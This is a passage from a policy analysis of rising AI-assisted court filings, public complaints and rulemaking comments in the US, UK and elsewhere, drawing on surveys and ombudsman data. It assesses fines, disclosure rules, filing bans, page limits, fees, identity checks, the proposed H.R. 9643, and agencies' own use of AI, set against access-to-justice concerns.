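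In September 2026, three judges of Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal warned that busy courts can "drown in a flood of filings". They were criticising a family lawyer for a motion they considered frivolous, late and full of "AI slop", and said they might refer her to the state bar. She denied using AI for any court filing (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*).

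In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal wrote that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI-generated submissions. The case involved a man without a lawyer who told her he had relied on AI. She described a growing number of long, incomprehensible and increasingly aggressive filings, but said only that she suspected AI had produced some of them. Alex Mok, a Vancouver lawyer, said the province also has too few judges to hear every application, and that AI could be one of several causes of delay (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*).

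### Surveys of judges and court staff

The most useful survey, Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), covered 116 judges and staff of US state and local courts. Almost two-thirds said they were seeing more AI-written filings from people without lawyers, and 35 percent blamed AI for a rise in long and inconsistent filings. With a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 35 percent figure would be about 9 points either way. The actual error could be larger, because people worried about AI may have been more willing to fill in the online questionnaire.

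Half of the respondents said caseloads had grown over the previous two years. But national caseloads were still below pre-pandemic levels, and had fallen 27 percent between 2012 and 2024. About a quarter said backlogs had grown, and about as many said they had shrunk. More than half had been short of staff in the past year, which would make any caseload feel heavier.

Other surveys of judges barely cover filings. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) asked a random sample of 502 federal judges how they use AI themselves, and 112 replied. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes interviews with 13 judges, nearly all of whom worried about invented cases, privacy or an avalanche of self-represented filings. The article groups these worries together, so it's unclear how many of the judges were worried about the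 number of filings. Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey of legislative staff.

### Complaints to public bodies

British officials have described similar changes outside the courts. In November 2026, TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* described an "AI clog" of more and longer complaints, which many public servants blame on chatbots. One complaint about a bin collection ran to 27 pages, according to CCMA, a trade body for call centres. Newport City Council in Wales faces a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints, Thomas (2026) reports in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*.

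The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) investigates complaints about UK government departments and the National Health Service in England. In March 2026 its chief executive, Rebecca Hilsenrath, told MPs on the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that a caseworker who rejects a complaint may receive a 20-page challenge half an hour later, often citing irrelevant law. She expected complaints that need an investigation to grow by more than 25 percent that year, up from about 10 percent, and the queue to reach about 3,400 cases. Her staff had become about 20 percent more productive over three years, but that wasn't enough to keep up. She still called wider access to complaints and to justice "a good thing" (*The work and performance of the PHSO*, 2026).

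Officials don't agree on how much of the growth in complaints AI explains. Wiltshire Council received 783 formal complaints in 2025–26, up 27 percent in a year. Eichler reports in *Wiltshire Council turns to AI as complaints surge* (2026) that the council said more residents were using AI, and that the resulting complaints were often longer and sometimes wrong about the law or the council's responsibilities. But Amerdeep Clarke, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, did not mention AI in a column in *News from the Ombudsman* (2026), and attributed a 33 percent national rise to a widening gap between what people expect from public services and what they get.

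PHSO's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025) reports that caseloads at six British ombudsman schemes grew by between 16 and 42 percent in two years. At the four schemes with published rates, investigators found at least some fault in between 71 and 86 percent of the complaints they decided. Those rates should be low if AI were mainly producing hopeless complaints, though staff may have screened out the worst ones first. The briefing lists AI as one of three likely causes of rising demand, alongside pressure on public services and greater public awareness, but says the causes are "insufficiently understood".

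AI can also increase complaints by telling people where to send them. The European Ombudsman (2026), who handles complaints about EU institutions, received 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54 percent from 2,264. The office thinks part of the rise came from AI tools suggesting it to people who wanted help. But its inquiries rose only 19 percent, from 415 to 492, so chatbots may be sending many people to an office that can't investigate their problem.

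Financial complaints show why counting AI-assisted letters can't measure AI's effect on the number of complaints. In a small early sample, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimated that AI had contributed to as many as 35 percent of people's responses to its initial assessments, but it has also reported its lowest complaint levels in two years. Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system* reports that complaints to AFCA, Australia's financial complaints body, rose 23 percent in a year to more than 30,000 in the first quarter of 2026, and that AFCA blames AI for irrelevant and inaccurate material. But AFCA (2026) had linked part of the previous year's growth to collapses in the financial advice sector, including 2,162 complaints about two failed funds.

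Nearly all these reports concern dispersed use of AI. The closest to concentrated use comes from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which has received responses of about 200 pages to provisional decisions of six to eight pages. The responses came from firms that represent consumers for a share of any award. The service considers the problem more serious when one firm handles many customers' complaints.

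### What officials can observe

Officials can reliably report the length and tone of what they receive. A 20-page reply within half an hour is strong evidence of AI, because hardly anyone could write one unaided. Officials are less reliable about causes. They notice AI most easily when it goes wrong, and may not recognise it in a careful person's well-written letter, so they probably underestimate both how many people use AI and how good the results are. They also seldom know whether the sender would have complained without AI, and an organisation short of money has some reason to emphasise the demand it faces.

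The federal court records only partly support the judges. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases have grown in number but have not taken longer to close, so "existential" describes a fear about the future better than the courts' present condition.

### Fines and disclosure rules

A fine for citing a non-existent case is meant to make people check their citations, but judges use fines cautiously against people without lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 New York cases within a year in which judges imposed sanctions or gave warnings over false material. Six involved people without lawyers, and the judges did not impose large fines on them.

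Liu and colleagues found that fabricated citations increased every year despite sanctions, but they might have increased faster without sanctions, so it is hard to tell whether fines work. A growing number of federal courts warn self-represented litigants that using AI could lead to fines or dismissal. Dismissal is especially harsh for someone with a good claim, who could lose the whole case because of a chatbot's mistake.

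Fines would barely affect the solvent manufacturer, which can pay someone to check its citations. Even without checking, the best legal model in Artificial Analysis's tests would put about two serious fabrications into sixty documents. Fines of $10,000 for each would total about $20,000, less than the $24,300 the company paid in filing fees.

Disclosure rules require filers to state whether they used AI, so that judges know which filings to check more carefully. NYSBA's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* points out that courts struggle to verify these statements, and the people most likely to submit invented cases may not know that the rule exists. A litigant who admits using a chatbot to correct her grammar would probably attract more suspicion than one who lies about using AI. Disclosure also becomes less useful as more filers use AI, because judges can't give every filing extra scrutiny.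 The manufacturer's lawyers could truthfully disclose their use of AI in all sixty suits without putting themselves at a disadvantage.

### Filing bans

Schiltz went further with the Minnesota man who used ChatGPT and Claude to return to court with 50 more filings. He ordered that any further papers from the man be "shredded without any additional notice", TechSpot reports. Before the order, court staff had to read, caption and docket every filing, however hopeless. A ban removes nearly all of that work and has the clearest immediate effect of any measure against a persistent individual litigant.

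It also carries the greatest risk for the person banned. If the man later found evidence that he was right about something, nobody at the court would read it. Judges can reduce this risk by requiring litigants to ask permission before filing, as English judges do with civil restraint orders, but someone then has to read the requests.

A ban applies to a named person and normally follows a record of abuse. The manufacturer could sue sixty towns in many courts, where each judge might see only one or two respectable complaints signed by a lawyer. If a court restricted the manufacturer, the company could pay local businesses to sue instead.

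### Page limits and shorter answers

Page limits force every litigant to choose their best points, and a richer party can't pay to exceed them. They are therefore one of the few measures that would restrict a manufacturer as much as a tenant. Chatbots make the limits easier to meet by shortening a draft in seconds, though someone without a lawyer may not know which facts to keep. The main weakness of page limits is that they apply to each document separately, so a litigant can still file fifty short motions unless the judge also limits the number of motions.

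Officials can also write shorter replies. Griffin warned that judges won't always have time to explain why an AI-generated argument is baseless. CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, a law firm's guide, advises that organisations commonly needn't answer every point in a long complaint and should concentrate on the central ones. This reduces the burden without turning anybody away, but a person whose one good argument was deep in a long complaint may never find out whether anyone read it. US agencies have less freedom to shorten their replies, since they must respond to every significant comment on a rule.

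### Fees

Filing fees discourage weak claims, but also good claims by people who can't pay. In the earlier example, a worker has a 5 percent chance of winning and AI cuts her drafting cost to $800. If the federal filing fee rose from $405 to $5,000, suing would be worthwhile only if she could win at least $116,000, unless the court waived the fee. The manufacturer would pay $300,000 in fees for its sixty suits. If each month of delay is worth $1 million to the company, it would recover those fees with nine days of delay.

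A fee aimed at bulk users works better. Since April 2025, the Financial Ombudsman Service has charged professional representatives £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, and it returns £175 if the customer wins. A firm that takes 30 percent of a £1,000 award makes £225 after the fee if it wins and loses £250 if it doesn't, so it must win about 53 percent of such cases to break even, before counting the cost of its own work. Consumers who complain for themselves still pay nothing. The fee may partly explain the recent low in complaints, but the number also depends on how banks and insurers treat their customers.

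Such a fee would be less effective against a principal that profits from delay, because the refund and the award don't matter to it. A large enough fee could still make a campaign unprofitable if officials could tell which filings came from the same principal.

### Checking who sent a comment

Agencies could check that a person, rather than software, submitted a comment, or that the person named on it did. A CAPTCHA makes automated submission harder and might have stopped Max Weiss's automated comments in 2019, but it would not stop someone from pasting in a chatbot's text. To check that the named person sent a comment, an agency can email them a link to confirm it. That would address the unauthorised use of names alleged in the South Coast and Bay Area campaigns, though it works less well if the organiser also controls the email addresses.

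Stricter checks, such as asking for an official identity document, would exclude some genuine commenters. A factory worker might not want to criticise her employer under her own name, and people without documents couldn't comment. An anonymous commenter may also have a good technical point, which the agency needs to hear whoever wrote it.

None of these checks would affect a company that signed all four thousand of its objections, or a campaign that had its supporters' consent.

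### Grouping comments, and H.R. 9643

In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises others on procedure, recommended that agencies consider software that groups identical or nearly identical comments. It said an agency could post one example with a count instead of thousands of copies. Genuine commenters lose little if the agency still reads any personal additions. But the recommendation came before ChatGPT, and a language model can now word every comment differently.

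The US House of Representatives' bill H.R. 9643, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), would turn much of this approach into law. It would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment, and to label mass comments where practicable. Agencies could post one sample from each group of mass comments, with the number received. The White House budget office would have 240 days to issue guidance, and each agency would need a policy on mass and computer-generated comments within a year. GAO would report within two years on how common computer-generated comments are and what effect they have.

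Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana sponsored the bill in June 2026, and it was among the documents for a House committee meeting on July 22. It does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027. An earlier version, H.R. 7528, did not become law in the previous Congress.

The bill would do little about concentrated use. It defines a mass comment as part of an organised set of identical or "substantively identical" comments from different signatories, so four thousand different objections from one manufacturer would fall outside the definition. By its own terms, the bill doesn't affect how agencies consider mass comments, so it would shorten the public docket without removing any duty to read them. Posting only one sample could also make fraud harder to find, since journalists exposed the California campaigns by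 contacting the people named on the messages.

### Software that reads comments

Some agencies already use AI to process comments on proposed rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to classify each comment as supportive, opposed or neutral, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules made this way.

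The legal risk comes from the duty of *reasoned decision-making*, which requires an agency to consider the relevant evidence and explain how it led to the final rule. Most AI systems can't give a reliable account of how they reached a conclusion, so an agency that let one make the decision would have trouble defending the result. An agency that used AI only to sort comments, and had staff read and answer the objections, would find its rule much easier to defend. But if the software overlooked one in a thousand of the manufacturer's four thousand objections, four would go unanswered, and a court might consider one of them significant.

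Counting supporters and opponents is probably the least useful task to automate, because the total has little legal weight. Software that looked for new factual claims would help staff more, though its mistakes would also matter more.

The advocacy group Public Citizen wants agencies to keep AI out of rulemaking altogether. Its memo *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) cites a warning that agencies might engage only superficially with the public if AI reads comments and drafts the replies. It also cites a lawsuit in which the National Student Legal Defense Network says the Department of Education appears to have done this. But an agency that refuses all such tools must rely on human readers alone to handle a growing volume of AI-written comments. If it can't hire more readers, its engagement may become superficial anyway.

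Judges are also using AI. More than 60 percent of the federal judges who answered the survey by Jaitley and colleagues had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports that Braswell and two other judges founded a consortium to train their colleagues. State judges and law clerks in the Thomson Reuters Institute survey expected AI to save them just over two hours a week this year. In the simple queue described earlier, a court at 95 percent of capacity that saved 5 percent of its time would cut its average backlog from 19 cases to about 9. That assumes judges use all the saved time to handle more cases, but many said they would use it for research and preparation.

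### The access-to-justice objection

Many of these measures work by making it harder to be heard, and the people they stop do not necessarily have the weakest claims. Before chatbots, the difficulty of writing a complaint already kept people out, favouring those who wrote well, spoke the language fluently or could pay a lawyer, whatever the merits of their case. The Financial Ombudsman Service notes that AI can help vulnerable people and those facing language barriers to present a complaint fairly. Judge Michael Scudder of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, sees "great promise" in AI for the same reason.

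On this view, some of the growth in filings is a success. PHSO's *Annual report 2025-2026* calls complaints a source of intelligence, "not a problem to be managed". A patient who reports a hospital's mistake may prevent another. According to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, self-represented plaintiffs in federal courts were already losing 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, so a high failure rate does not show that AI is filling courts with meritless cases.

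The same principle also gives officials a reason to act. The Financial Ombudsman Service is free to consumers and has limited staff, so when staff spend an afternoon checking invented decisions, other people wait longer for help with their cases. Those people have a claim to justice as well, and some may be too ill or discouraged to send 20 pages. A good measure therefore reduces wasted work without reducing the number of people who get a hearing. Asking people to check their drafts, giving them a short form and answering only the main points all do this better than fines or higher fees.

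Britain's information regulator, the ICO, has mostly taken that approach to *freedom of information* requests, which let anyone ask a public body for its records. UK government departments have received record numbers of these requests, according to Markson's *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (2026). Staff told the regulator that AI-written requests were often complex and sometimes misquoted the law. The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) leaves the law unchanged and offers wording that encourages responsible use of AI. Slaughter and May's *AI-generated DSARs* explains that an authority can't refuse a request merely because AI wrote it. In *New ICO guidance* (2026), mySociety, a charity that helps people make such requests, welcomes easier contact with public bodies but accepts that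 the burden on them is real. No figures yet show whether the guidance has reduced that burden.

### Restraining a rich principal

To restrain the solvent manufacturer, a measure has to count everything it sends together. Freedom of information laws come closest to doing this. The law firm Wiggin notes that authorities may consider refusing requests that are excessively burdensome or that use AI to ask repeatedly for similar information. British authorities can also refuse a request that would take more than 18 hours of work, or 24 hours in central government, and can add together related requests from people who appear to be acting in concert. A hundred related requests of two hours each would exceed either limit, even if each were signed by a different person. However, an authority may also refuse residents who are genuinely working together.

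US courts have some similar powers. They can combine related lawsuits and make a litigant who acts in bad faith pay the other side's legal costs. Unlike a flat fee, a cost order grows with the damage a campaign does, but bad faith is hard to prove when each suit has an arguable basis. There is no such limit for comments on rules, and an agency that set one would need to avoid excluding a company with forty good objections. It could instead ask anyone who sends hundreds of objections to rank and index them. This would add no work for ordinary commenters, although a court might still require the agency to answer significant objections ranked near the bottom.

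All of these powers depend on knowing which submissions were made for the same person or organization. That is easy when a company files in its own name, but harder when it works through consultants, trade groups or paid plaintiffs.
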